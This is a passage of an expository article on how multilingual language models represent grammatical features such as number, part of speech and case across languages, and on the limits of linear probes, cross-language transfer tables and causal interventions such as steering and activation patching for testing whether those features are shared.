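Chang and colleagues found that each language regularly uses only 3,000 to 24,000 of XLM-R's 250,000 tokens. On average, 99.5% of the tokens the model predicted were either in the input language's vocabulary or among 945 tokens that nearly all the languages share, mostly numbers, punctuation and short Latin sequences.

Suppose a step along an axis adds 1 to the scores of both "are" and its German counterpart "sind". In an English sentence where "are" had a probability of 30% and "is" had 60%, the step raises "are" to about 54%. In a German sentence where "are" had a probability of one in a million, the same step raises it to about two in a million. A researcher who measured only the probability of "are" would conclude that the axis affects number in English and does almost nothing in German.

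Comparing the plural form with the singular form in each language avoids this mistake. The step adds 1 to the plural form's score and leaves the singular form's score unchanged, so log P(are) − log P(is) in English and log P(sind) − log P(ist) in German both rise by exactly 1. Comparisons of an axis's effects across languages should therefore measure the contrast between a feature's values, using each language's own words.

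Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) measure effects this way in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They compare the rise in probability of the word an intervention should produce with the fall in probability of the original word, using "is" and "are" in English and "è" and "sono" in Italian. This requires a comparable contrast in both languages. Chinese has no grammatical number, so they could not include it in their test of number agreement. They warn that Arabic's third number category, the dual, might disrupt the transfer of an intervention from English.

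### Four combinations

Earlier layers can write the same feature or different features to an axis across languages, and later layers can use that axis in the same way or in different ways, which gives four combinations.

| | Same use in A and B | Different use in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| **Same feature written** | z carries number in both, and sets the number of the verb in both | z carries number in both, but sets the number of the verb only in A |
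| **Different features written** | z marks nouns in A and names in B, and leads to a capital letter in both | z carries number in A and tense in B, and affects the matching verb form in each |

In all four cases, z can have the same distribution in both languages. A study can use labelled tokens to distinguish the top row from the bottom row, and interventions to distinguish the left column from the right. If it uses only one of these methods, two cases remain possible.

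The top-right combination could arise for an ordinary linguistic reason, such as only one of the languages having verbs that agree with their subjects. The two-neuron network is an example of the bottom-right combination. The bottom-left one depends partly on how the researcher describes the feature. For example, German capitalises all nouns and English capitalises names, so someone could say the axis in the table carries the same feature in both languages, "this word takes a capital letter".

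Lee and colleagues discuss an example from outside language, in which researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and used linear probes to find out which squares held black or white stones. The probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead probed for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black and white alternate turns, so a direction for "my stone" means "black" on one move and "white" on the next. The encoding stays the same from turn to turn only when it is described by owner. Likewise, an axis that is reversed between two languages might carry one feature that the researcher has not yet identified.

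### Why one might expect sharing

The main argument for expecting shared features is that they need fewer parameters. If 50 languages mark grammatical number, a model that learns number separately for each needs 50 sets of weights for the same job. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. There is also some evidence that models share more features across languages as they train. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that neurons specialised for a concept in one language increasingly become specialised for it in others. Late in training, activating neurons found with Spanish text could make the model write about the concept in English.

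The two-neuron network also saves space, by keeping two features on one axis instead of two, so the need to save space does not determine how a model uses any particular axis. Quirke and colleagues speculate that a related need could lead a model to make a response depend on language. A model has more word sequences to recognise than neurons, by a wide margin, so unrelated text may partly activate the neurons for a German sequence. Requiring the German signal as well would reduce these false responses.

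Brinkmann and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on similar amounts of text in many languages may start with separate abstractions for each language and never merge them into shared ones. They suspect that a model trained mostly on English may do better, because it first learns robust abstractions in one language and then extends them to others.

If models share features to save parameters, smaller models should share more. Boguraev and colleagues tested this prediction on number agreement, pronoun gender and a type of embedded question. They located a direction that controls each construction in one language, intervened on the same direction in another, and measured how well the effect transferred. Model size had no significant overall effect on transfer at any of the nine sentence positions they examined. This is only weak evidence against the economy argument, because they tested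 just four models, with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, which may all be small enough to need sharing or all large enough not to.

The similarity of the languages mattered much more. Transfer was consistently above the level of the controls, even between some languages with different scripts, but at all nine positions it was weaker the more the languages' syntax differed. We would not expect this gradient from an argument from economy alone. It is therefore safer to expect sharing in general between Spanish and Italian than between English and Korean, but even for a close pair, that expectation does not establish whether a given axis is shared. Similar geometry cannot replace a test either, since Bogdanov and Huang found that swapping feature values between languages was not reliably safer when the languages were more similar.

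### Whether language is a separate factor

If a model kept language apart from everything else it represents, one might hope that z would have the same effect whatever the language. Marinov and colleagues examined how separate language is in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B. For each of their 28 language pairs, they took words and their translations, calculated the differences between the corresponding vectors in the model's output matrix, and averaged them to get a direction. They then measured the overlap between two such directions, γ and γ′, as

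γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the covariance in this way removes overlap that comes only from the general shape of the space.

Most directions for language pairs with no language in common had almost no overlap. The exceptions tended to involve related languages, and directions involving German also overlapped with directions for capitalisation. Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are "largely separable but not independent". When they added a language direction to the model's representation of a text, the odds of words in the intended language rose fairly steadily, but this gave little control over the text the model then wrote.

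In a space with so many dimensions, small overlaps are expected by chance. In Qwen3-4B, whose vectors have 2,560 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Lee and colleagues note that this has weakened earlier claims about orthogonal concepts. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and so give more weight to the exceptions, because chance would not explain their pattern. Their word pairs are also imperfect. Punglia and colleagues observe that translating a text changes its tokens and wording as well as its language, so a direction estimated from translations may reflect all three. The eight languages are also all Germanic or Romance and use the Latin alphabet.

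Even perfect separation would not show how the model uses other axes. In the two-neuron network, z and ℓ are at right angles, and z is independent of ℓ because it has the same distribution in both languages. But ℓ still determines whether z affects number or tense. This dependence arises in the next layer, while Marinov and colleagues studied the model's embedding and output spaces and left the layers between them to future work.

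A direction can also be easy to find but have no effect where researchers test for one. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied directions that separate closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian. A sparse set of features reproduced these directions at the last input token in two late layers, with an R² of 0.91 to 0.95. However, none of the features the study identified made the model switch languages.

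When a language direction has an effect, that effect can depend on the starting point. In all eight comparisons that involved English, Srivastav found that steering a model towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering it away. In one model with about 2 billion parameters, steering between English and Spanish worked in 45% of the settings towards English and 23% away from it. A nonlinear response could explain this difference, but so could a constant preference for English words, which would make it easier to push the output towards English even in a linear model.

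### One direction with many effects

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fixed direction has different effects across prompts in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, here about 65,000. Each direction is called an SAE feature. Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of its direction from the vector, so the immediate change always lies along the same line. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts, let the rest of the model run, and compared the resulting changes in the output scores.

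The researchers first looked at features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating a word. These features mattered for the tasks. With one type of SAE, removing 16 of them cut translation accuracy from 100% to 66%, while removing similar sets of other features left it at 97.5% on average. But of the 239 features selected across all tasks and SAE types, only three changed the scores in one consistent direction. Another three had effects within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 showed no pattern that met the criteria.

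Features tied to facts, such as the country a city belongs to, had more structured effects. Depending on the type of SAE, 14 to 36% of these features with enough data showed some low-dimensional pattern, but only 25 of about 10,600 had a single consistent direction.

These results are direct evidence that the effect of a fixed step can vary after it passes through the later layers of a trained model. They do not show that features change their function. A feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, which Hoang and colleagues give as a likely reason for the diffuse effects. Its effect would look inconsistent when measured token by token, but consistent when measured by whether the model copied the right word. Their experiments also varied the prompt rather than the language itself, and tested only one layer of one small model.

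### The search for a natural example

No published study appears to have found a natural case in which two languages have matching distributions along an axis in a trained multilingual model, but the axis affects a different feature in each. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because few researchers have looked for them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that relatively little work tests whether findings about a model's internals keep their meaning or causal role across languages.

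One neuron comes fairly close to using the same axis differently in English and Russian. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists the neurons that help a model choose between verb forms in English sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". One of them, in a late layer, activates most positively on the English pronoun "it" and most negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, some masculine and some feminine. So the two signs of the axis seem to be associated with different kinds of words in the two languages. But the neuron's distributions in the two languages are unlikely to match, because English is at one extreme and Russian at the other, and a list of the words that activate it most does not show how its negative values affect the output in Russian.

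## Testing a named feature in each language

To test a named feature, Chang and colleagues first found an axis that separates its values, then checked whether each value falls in the same place on that axis in every language. This is a form of matching within classes, so it can expose a reversed axis. How much it can establish depends on how researchers choose the axis and measure agreement between languages.

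### Linear discriminant analysis

Chang and colleagues chose their axes with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which they also used to find the axes that separate languages. The algorithm starts from vectors with class labels, such as noun, verb and adjective, and has four steps:

1. Average the vectors in each class to get the class means.
2. Compute S_within, the average covariance of the vectors around the mean of their own class.
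3. Compute S_between, the covariance of the class means around the overall mean.
4. Find the axis a with the largest ratio

J(a) = (aᵀ S_between a) / (aᵀ S_within a)

The numerator of the ratio is the variance of the class means along the axis, and the denominator is the variance of tokens within a class. The axis that maximizes the ratio is the eigenvector of S_within⁻¹ S_between with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue equals the ratio along that axis. Further eigenvectors give more axes, up to one fewer in total than the number of classes.

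With two classes, the LDA axis is S_within⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. Suppose the means of nouns and verbs differ by 2 on one coordinate and by 1 on another, and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25, with no correlation. The line through the two means has direction (2, 1). LDA divides each difference by the variance on that coordinate and gets (0.5, 4), which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. If the classes are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 87% of tokens correctly on the LDA axis and 73% on the line through the means. An axis can therefore separate classes well even if the vectors vary little along it.

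### Position and part of speech in XLM-R

The first feature was a token's position in the 512-token sequence. Chang and colleagues took every sixteenth position, sampled 8,000 vectors per position across all the languages, and used LDA to separate the positions. They projected tokens from all positions onto the resulting axes. From the plots, they could tell a token's approximate position without knowing its language.

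On some axes the positions formed a curve from the start of the sequence to the end. On others they formed rings, which Chang and colleagues call toruses, and in three dimensions they formed a spiral. A ring is a convenient way to store relative position. If a token at position p sits at the angle 2πp/P on a circle of radius r, where P is the number of positions per turn, the dot product of the vectors for positions p and q is

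r² cos(2π(p − q)/P)

If a model encodes position on a ring, the dot product of two tokens' position vectors depends only on the distance between the tokens. Attention scores are dot products, so a layer could use this to find nearby tokens. But a ring needs two axes, and along either one alone, the coordinate z rises and falls as the position increases. If the ring's period P is 64, for example, tokens at positions 100 and 164 have the same z. The coordinate can therefore vary with position in the same way in every language without identifying the position.

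Chang and colleagues took part-of-speech labels from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts that covers 61 of their 88 languages. They sampled 8,000 vectors per tag from these languages and ran LDA on a few tags at a time. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, the tokens clustered by part of speech along two axes, regardless of language. When they ran LDA on all 17 tags at once, the first three axes mostly separated punctuation, numbers and symbols from everything else.

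Both kinds of axis were stable across layers. Position axes from layer eight gave nearly identical curves in layers two to eleven, and part-of-speech axes from layer eight gave similar clusters in layers one to ten. The layers within these ranges seem to add little to the residual stream along these directions. The information is therefore still available to later layers, but it would persist even if no layer used it.

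### How strong the evidence is

Position is an easy test, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Before the first layer, XLM-R adds a vector to each token's embedding that depends only on the token's position, so every language starts with the same encoding of position. That encoding stays shared unless later layers change it differently for different languages. Part of speech is a harder test because the model has to represent Spanish and Chinese nouns similarly without receiving part-of-speech tags.

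Chang and colleagues, however, gave each token every tag that annotators had given it anywhere in Universal Dependencies. A token such as "run" therefore counted as both a noun and a verb in every sentence, so the test cannot show whether the axis distinguishes the two uses. Related languages also share many tokens, and a shared token enters the network as the same vector in each language. This overlap could explain some of the agreement between languages, especially in early layers.

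They also judged the agreement by eye. With 8,000 vectors per tag and 61 languages, each language contributes about 130 points per tag, so one language with a different arrangement would be easy to miss in a plot. A score for each language would have been more informative.

Pooling the languages before running LDA has a subtler effect, because it favours axes on which the languages coincide. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of tokens from languages A and B, half of them plural, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class in each language. LDA would then rate three possible axes as follows:

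| Axis | Plural and singular means in A | Plural and singular means in B | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 4 |
| Used only in A | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0 |

On the reversed axis, the pooled plurals and the pooled singulars both average 0, so there is no difference between the class means. In a 768-dimensional space, LDA will tend to return a shared axis if there is one, even if each language also has its own, stronger axis for the same feature. The part-of-speech result is therefore good evidence that XLM-R has some axes on which nouns, verbs and adjectives fall in similar places across many languages. It doesn't show how much of each language's information about part of speech lies on those axes. A stronger test is to leave one language out when finding the axis, then measure how well the axis separates the classes in that language.

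### Training a probe in one language and scoring it in another

A linear probe multiplies a vector by a list of weights and compares the result with a threshold. The weights define an axis, so applying a probe trained on language A to language B tests whether A's axis separates the same classes in B. The table below shows invented results for every pair of four languages, as the percentage of correct answers when classifying grammatical number with equal numbers of singulars and plurals.

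| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 90 | 8 | 51 |
| B | 91 | 94 | 10 | 49 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 95 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| Random labels, same language | 58 | 57 | 60 | 52 |

Guessing is right 50% of the time. In B, B's own probe is right 94% of the time and A's probe 90%, so A and B largely share an axis. In C, A's probe is right only 8% of the time, which is what a reversed axis would produce. If it had scored about 50%, number in C would probably lie on a different axis, since C's own probe works well. The results for D are uninformative because even D's own probe barely beats guessing. A's probe averages 50% across B, C and D, so reporting only that average would hide the differences between them.

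The last row is a check on memorisation. A probe with enough capacity can memorise which words are plural, whatever the model encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and training a second probe on these control labels. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. On English part-of-speech tags in ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real labels and 71.2% with the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

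Researchers still use control labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes them in its review of current methods. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that random labels may create a trivial task unlike language, because each word has exactly one label and a lookup table could solve it. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 20% of cases, a table that guesses this label for new words is right 96% of the time.

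In a table of results for each pair of training and test languages, control labels matter mainly on the diagonal, where the two languages are the same. Memorising English words does not help with Chinese ones, so successful transfer is itself evidence against memorisation, unless the languages share words or endings.

Transfer can also fail because of the threshold. Suppose B has the same axis as A, but all its projections are 2 units higher, with plurals at +3, singulars at +1, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. A's threshold at 0 labels nearly every token plural and is right only 51% of the time. The axis still ranks a random plural above a random singular 99.8% of the time, a measure called AUC (area under the curve). Reporting both accuracy and AUC would show whether the direction or only the threshold differs.

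### Early results on syntax

Several early studies used Multilingual BERT (mBERT), Google's masked-word model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) tested whether mBERT represents sentence structure in the same subspace across 11 languages. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" both depend on "chased", so they are two links apart. The paper's probe is a matrix T, trained to make the squared distance ‖T(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² as close as possible to the number of links between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are mBERT's vectors for those words.

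The probe recovered 76.8% of the links on average when trained on the test language, and 70.4% when trained on the other ten languages instead. The baselines were much lower, at 52.9% for a copy of mBERT with random attention layers and 47.9% for linking each word to the next. For each language, Chi and colleagues compared the two probes' gains over the better baseline. On average, the gain from training on the other ten languages was 70.5% of the gain from training on the test language, though for Chinese it was only about a third.

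This probe cannot detect a reversed encoding, because all the distances would stay the same if every projection in one language changed sign. Chi and colleagues also looked at the difference vectors T(hᵢ − hⱼ), which do depend on sign. Vectors from English and French clustered together by grammatical relation, though Chi and colleagues judged the clusters mainly from plots.

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers in 24 languages to tell the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects. In a late layer of mBERT, the classifiers averaged 82.61% accuracy in languages they had not been trained on. Each classifier had a hidden layer of 64 units, so the boundary it learned in the vector space need not correspond to a single axis.

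Transfer varies between features as well as languages. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained linear probes for dozens of features in seven languages and tested them on six others. The probes recognised nouns and verbs fairly well in the new languages, but recognised adjectives poorly in Chinese and even more poorly in Tagalog and Yoruba. A shared noun axis therefore does not show that the model shares parts of speech in general.

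### Results from newer models

More recent studies use next-word models and often test a more abstract feature, whether a sentence is grammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on English sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In Gemma-2-9B, the English probe had an AUC of 0.65 (Russian) to 0.83 (Swedish) in six other languages, where 0.5 is chance. The probability the model gives the sentence had an AUC of 0.47 to 0.66. In the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's AUC was only 0.57 to 0.68. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one.

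Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a simpler probe whose axis is the difference between the mean vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. They tested English probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In two Llama models, these probes succeeded only slightly less often than probes trained on the language being tested. In Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, they succeeded far less often. Whether languages share an axis for grammaticality therefore seems to depend on the model. Even when trained and tested on the same language, the successful non-English probes averaged only 61.4% accuracy, so the axis may not capture most of what makes a sentence grammatical.

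Probe transfer between languages need not be symmetric. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) tested probes for whether the model can answer a question. Probes trained on languages with a lot of training text worked well in their own language but poorly in languages with little text, whereas probes trained on low-resource languages such as Khmer transferred comparatively well. This can happen if two axes carry the feature in a high-resource language but only one of them does in a low-resource language. A probe trained on the low-resource language relies on the shared axis, so it works in both. A probe trained on the high-resource language also gives some weight to the other axis, which adds noise in the low-resource language.

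The most useful recent criticism of these tables concerns the diagonal, where each probe is tested in the language it was trained on. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes on XGLM-1.7B in 17 languages to tell correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement. The probes transferred less well between languages whose syntax differed more (correlation −0.66). But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than chance in their own languages, and these were four of the five languages least like the rest of the sample. Leaving them out weakened the correlation to −0.47 and halved the variance explained.

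Dropping the four languages also narrows the range of distances, which by itself weakens a correlation, so Rahbar does not conclude that the remaining half was an artefact. Rahbar cannot separate the two explanations with this sample. Control labels would not reveal the problem, because they show whether a probe measures the feature or memorises words. Comparing languages also assumes that the probes measure the feature about equally well. Low transfer to Turkish is evidence of separate encodings only if a probe trained on Turkish works on Turkish.

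### When categories do not correspond

Scoring a probe across languages requires labels that both languages share, and sometimes they share none. Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, German adds neuter, and Swedish nouns are common or neuter. A researcher who tests a Spanish gender probe on Swedish has to decide which Swedish class counts as feminine, and no choice is clearly right. Even when two languages use the same class names, a noun and its translation may belong to different classes. The word for "table" is feminine in Spanish and masculine in German. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) reports earlier evidence that gender information transfers better between languages with similar gender categories, and that this similarity matters more than whether the languages are related. Its own experiments cover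 only Spanish and French, which have the same two classes.

The nominative, the case that typically marks subjects, is a more misleading example because annotators gave it the same label in every language. Shapiro and colleagues found that a probe trained on Spanish alone identified Spanish nominative words with an F1 score of 0.96, while a probe trained on six languages, including Spanish, scored 0.14 on those words. They infer that mBERT encodes the nominative differently in each language, so that the languages gave the six-language probe conflicting signals.

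Another possible explanation is that mBERT encodes subjects in the same way in Spanish and Turkish, and only the annotations differ. In the Spanish annotations, only pronouns have a nominative form, while in Turkish, nouns, verbs and adjectives can have one too. The pooled probe may have learned to label all subjects nominative. If a Spanish text contained 100 nominative pronouns and 1,200 subject nouns, a probe that labelled all 1,300 words nominative would also have an F1 score of 0.14. Counting which words the probe labels wrongly would help to decide between the two explanations.

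Even "subject" is not the same category in every language. In English, the subject of "she arrived" has the same form as the subject of "she chased him". Basque, an ergative language, marks the subject of a verb like "arrive" the same way as an object. To make use of this difference, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained classifiers only on sentences with both a subject and an object, then applied them to subjects in sentences without an object. Classifiers trained on Basque, and on Hindi and Urdu, which are partly ergative, were more likely to label these nouns as objects, including when tested on other languages. So the boundary between subjects and objects was similar enough to transfer, but still reflected the grammar of the training language. The evidence is limited because it comes from one ergative language and two partly ergative ones.

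A feature may also be hard to find because the word does not mark it. As *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) explains, German nouns are mostly not inflected for case, and the article that marks case also marks gender. The article "der" is nominative before a masculine noun and dative or genitive before a feminine one. If a case probe from another language fails on German nouns, it may be because the case information is weak at the noun or is found at the article.

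### When the probe depends on something else

High transfer can be misleading too, because a probe uses whatever separates the classes. Suppose that in every language, 80% of subjects and 30% of objects refer to people or animals. On a test with equal numbers of subjects and objects, a probe that responded only to animacy would be right 75% of the time in each language, without any information about grammatical role.

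Papadimitriou and colleagues found that animacy affects their classifiers. After accounting for grammatical role, animacy raised a noun's probability of being labelled a subject by 16%. Nominative or ergative case raised it by 15%, and the classifiers did not clearly classify the subjects of passive sentences, such as "the lawyer was chased by a cat". Grammatical role still had an effect of its own. The feature that transfers between languages is therefore probably a mixture of grammatical role and the properties that typical subjects have.

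One remedy is to remove the correlated feature from the axis. For grammaticality, Li and Kim computed a second direction φ from contrasts such as plausible versus implausible events, and subtracted its share from the probe's direction θ:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

The new axis is at right angles to φ. The probes worked about as well after this change, which suggests that plausibility and similar properties were not the main reason for their success. As a control, Li and Kim instead subtracted an average of directions taken from other grammaticality tests, and the probes then failed. But they had data on the correlated features only in English, so such features could still contribute to transfer between languages. The subtraction also removes only one direction, and a correlated feature may affect several.

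Script is an easily overlooked correlate, because languages with similar grammar often share an alphabet. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for units (neurons or SAE features) that are active mainly for one language. They then rewrote text from languages such as Hindi in Latin letters and repeated the search. For languages with non-Latin scripts, typically less than 30% of the units found in either version appeared in both, and almost none of the units for the romanised text were also units for English.

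The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that could translate the romanised text reasonably well, so an inability to process that text does not explain the result. Shuffling the words made much less difference. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean, the overlap between the units for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 70%. Units that someone might label "Hindi" therefore seem to respond mainly to Hindi in its usual script.

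The results of Verma and colleagues show why transfer between Spanish and Portuguese is weak evidence for a shared abstract feature, since a plural probe could rely on the final "s" in both languages. Shapiro and colleagues' Croatian probe found conditional verbs in Slovenian with an F1 score of 0.95, and they attribute this to auxiliaries that the two languages share, such as "bi". Verma and colleagues selected units for being specific to a language, so their results do not show that language-neutral axes depend on script.

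Testing across scripts reduces the problem. Of the single-language probes that Shapiro and colleagues tested on Arabic, the Hebrew one worked best, although its highest overall F1 score was only 0.56. Hebrew and Arabic are related but use different alphabets, so matching letters cannot explain the transfer. Romanisation could also serve as a control. If a number probe trained on Hindi in Devanagari also works on the same sentences in Latin letters, the axis does not depend on the script. A failure would be harder to interpret, because romanised Hindi is rarer in training data and the model may represent it less well.

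### Why a probe cannot show use

Suppose a number probe passes all these tests at layer eight of a model. It works equally well in every language and script, it is highly selective, and animacy has no effect on it. Now suppose a second model is identical up to layer eight but subtracts (z − c)a from each vector before passing it on, where a is the probe's axis and c is a constant. Every probe trained at layer eight gives the same results in both models because the vectors there are the same. But in the second model, every later layer receives the same projection, c, for every token, so nothing after layer eight can depend on z.

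A third model could have the same first eight layers, but later layers that use z to choose verb endings in Spanish and to do something unrelated in Chinese. The probe results would again be identical. Transfer scores can show that z varies with number in the same way in each language, but calculating them doesn't involve the weights that determine z's later effects, even with more data, more languages and better controls.

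Li and Kim found that their probes and the probabilities of whole sentences captured partly different information about grammaticality, and they infer that some of what a model encodes does not reach its output. Chang and colleagues note that effects on the output must be verified separately, which they did not do for the position and part-of-speech axes. Boguraev and colleagues describe how such doubts about probes led researchers towards causal methods. To tell the three models apart, a researcher has to change z during a run and measure the effect on the output in each language.

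## Changing a representation and watching the output in each language

In a causal intervention, researchers change an internal vector while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. The coarsest interventions shift or replace all of the vector's coordinates at once. They can show that later layers use something in the vector, but not which axis it lies on. Changing the vector along a single axis can show how that axis affects the output, if researchers have found a suitable one.

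### Moving one language's vectors towards another's

Chang and colleagues edited XLM-R's vectors for text in one language, A, so that they resembled the vectors of another language, B, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. Their simplest edit adds the difference between the two languages' means:

h → h + (μ_B − μ_A)

Every token moves by the same amount, so A's cloud of vectors ends up centred on B's mean with its shape unchanged.

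Another edit uses the directions in which B's vectors vary most. For each language, Chang and colleagues kept enough of these directions to account for most of the variance, typically about 335 out of 768. If the columns of the matrix V_B are B's directions, the projection onto B's subspace is

h → V_B V_Bᵀ (h − μ_B) + μ_B

This keeps the part of h − μ_B that lies along B's directions and sets everything else to B's average. Each edit alone made XLM-R predict more tokens from B's vocabulary, by similar amounts. The two edits combined are

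h → V_B V_Bᵀ (h − μ_A) + μ_B

The combined edit raised the share of predicted tokens in B's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the share in A's from 75% to 21%. Almost all of the initial 10% were tokens that both languages use. These figures are averages over layers, edited one at a time, and over language pairs, whose results differed widely.

The differences between the means therefore affect which language's tokens XLM-R predicts. But a token counts towards B's share whether or not it fits the sentence. If an edit made XLM-R fill every gap in a Chinese text with the Spanish word "casa", the share of Spanish tokens would be 100%. The measure does not show whether number, tense or any other feature keeps its function after the shift.

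Later work has tested the same kind of edit more strictly, by using it to improve task performance. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds one mean-difference vector per language while a model learns a task from examples in another language. This improved results for every combination of model and dataset in the study, so the edit must leave much of the information the tasks need usable. However, it still shifts the representation along many axes at once.

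### Projecting onto another language's directions

Chang and colleagues also tested how well XLM-R processes text in A using only B's directions. For this they re-centred B's subspace on A's mean:

h → V_B V_Bᵀ (h − μ_A) + μ_A

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread over. Projecting A's vectors onto A's own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, and projecting them onto B's subspace without re-centring raised it a lot. With re-centring, projecting onto B's subspace in the middle layers gave only moderately higher perplexity than projecting onto A's own. The directions that matter for predicting text in A are therefore largely among those in which B varies.

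Two languages can share directions but use them to encode different features. Suppose both languages vary along the same two axes, u and v, but A encodes number along u and tense along v, while B encodes tense along u and number along v. Both subspaces are the same plane, so projecting A's vectors onto B's plane leaves them and the perplexity unchanged. Perplexity would also stay the same if B encoded number along u with the sign reversed. The projection matrix V_B V_Bᵀ depends only on the plane the axes span, and the model only processes text in A, so the test doesn't measure how B uses the axes.

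Editing vectors along the position or part-of-speech axes would have been a more specific test, but Chang and colleagues did not do this. They could have moved verbs to where nouns lie on the part-of-speech axis, separately in each language, and checked whether XLM-R then treated the verbs more like nouns.

### Copying a whole vector between translation prompts

Activation patching copies an internal vector, or part of one, from one run of a model into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether a word's meaning and the output language can change independently in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B.

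They gave the model two prompts, each with five example translations followed by a new word to translate. In one version, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. At one layer, they copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the corresponding place in the target run. The remaining layers then ran as usual. The most likely output depended on the layer:

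| Layer of the copy | Most likely output | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| about 16–31 | "book" in Italian | the output language and the concept |

So in this task, the vector at the last token contains the output language several layers before it contains the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall that found the opposite.

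None of these copies produced "book" in Chinese, which would require changing only the concept. To do that, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token of the word to be translated, rather than at the last token of the prompt, in a chosen layer and every later one. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave a high probability to "book" in Chinese. Starting later was too late because the last token of the prompt already contained the concept "lemon".

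Two hypotheses could explain this result. Under the first, the model represents a concept independently of language and needs only one process per output language for turning concepts into words. Under the second, the model has a separate version of the concept for each language and needs a separate process for each pair of languages.

To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same concept from five source prompts, which all had different input and output languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part c and a language part ℓᵢ, the average is

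(1/5) Σᵢ (c + ℓᵢ) = c + (1/5) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

Averaging the vectors across languages leaves the concept part intact. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would mix five versions, and the model should translate the concept less well. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise that probability, so the improvement did not come simply from averaging over different example words. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and the explicitly multilingual Aya 23 8B. Models also wrote definitions from the averaged vectors that were about as good as those they wrote from an ordinary prompt.

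The test is slightly weaker because Chinese was among the five input languages, so one of the averaged vectors came from the word that the model had to produce. This may have contributed to the improvement, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a single vector from the German-to-Italian prompt also led to a high probability for the Chinese word.

In *When Meanings Meet* (2026), Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. Even early in training, the model translated the averaged vectors about as accurately as ordinary words, or better, for most language pairs. How well a language was aligned with the shared representation depended on how much of the training data was in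 that language.

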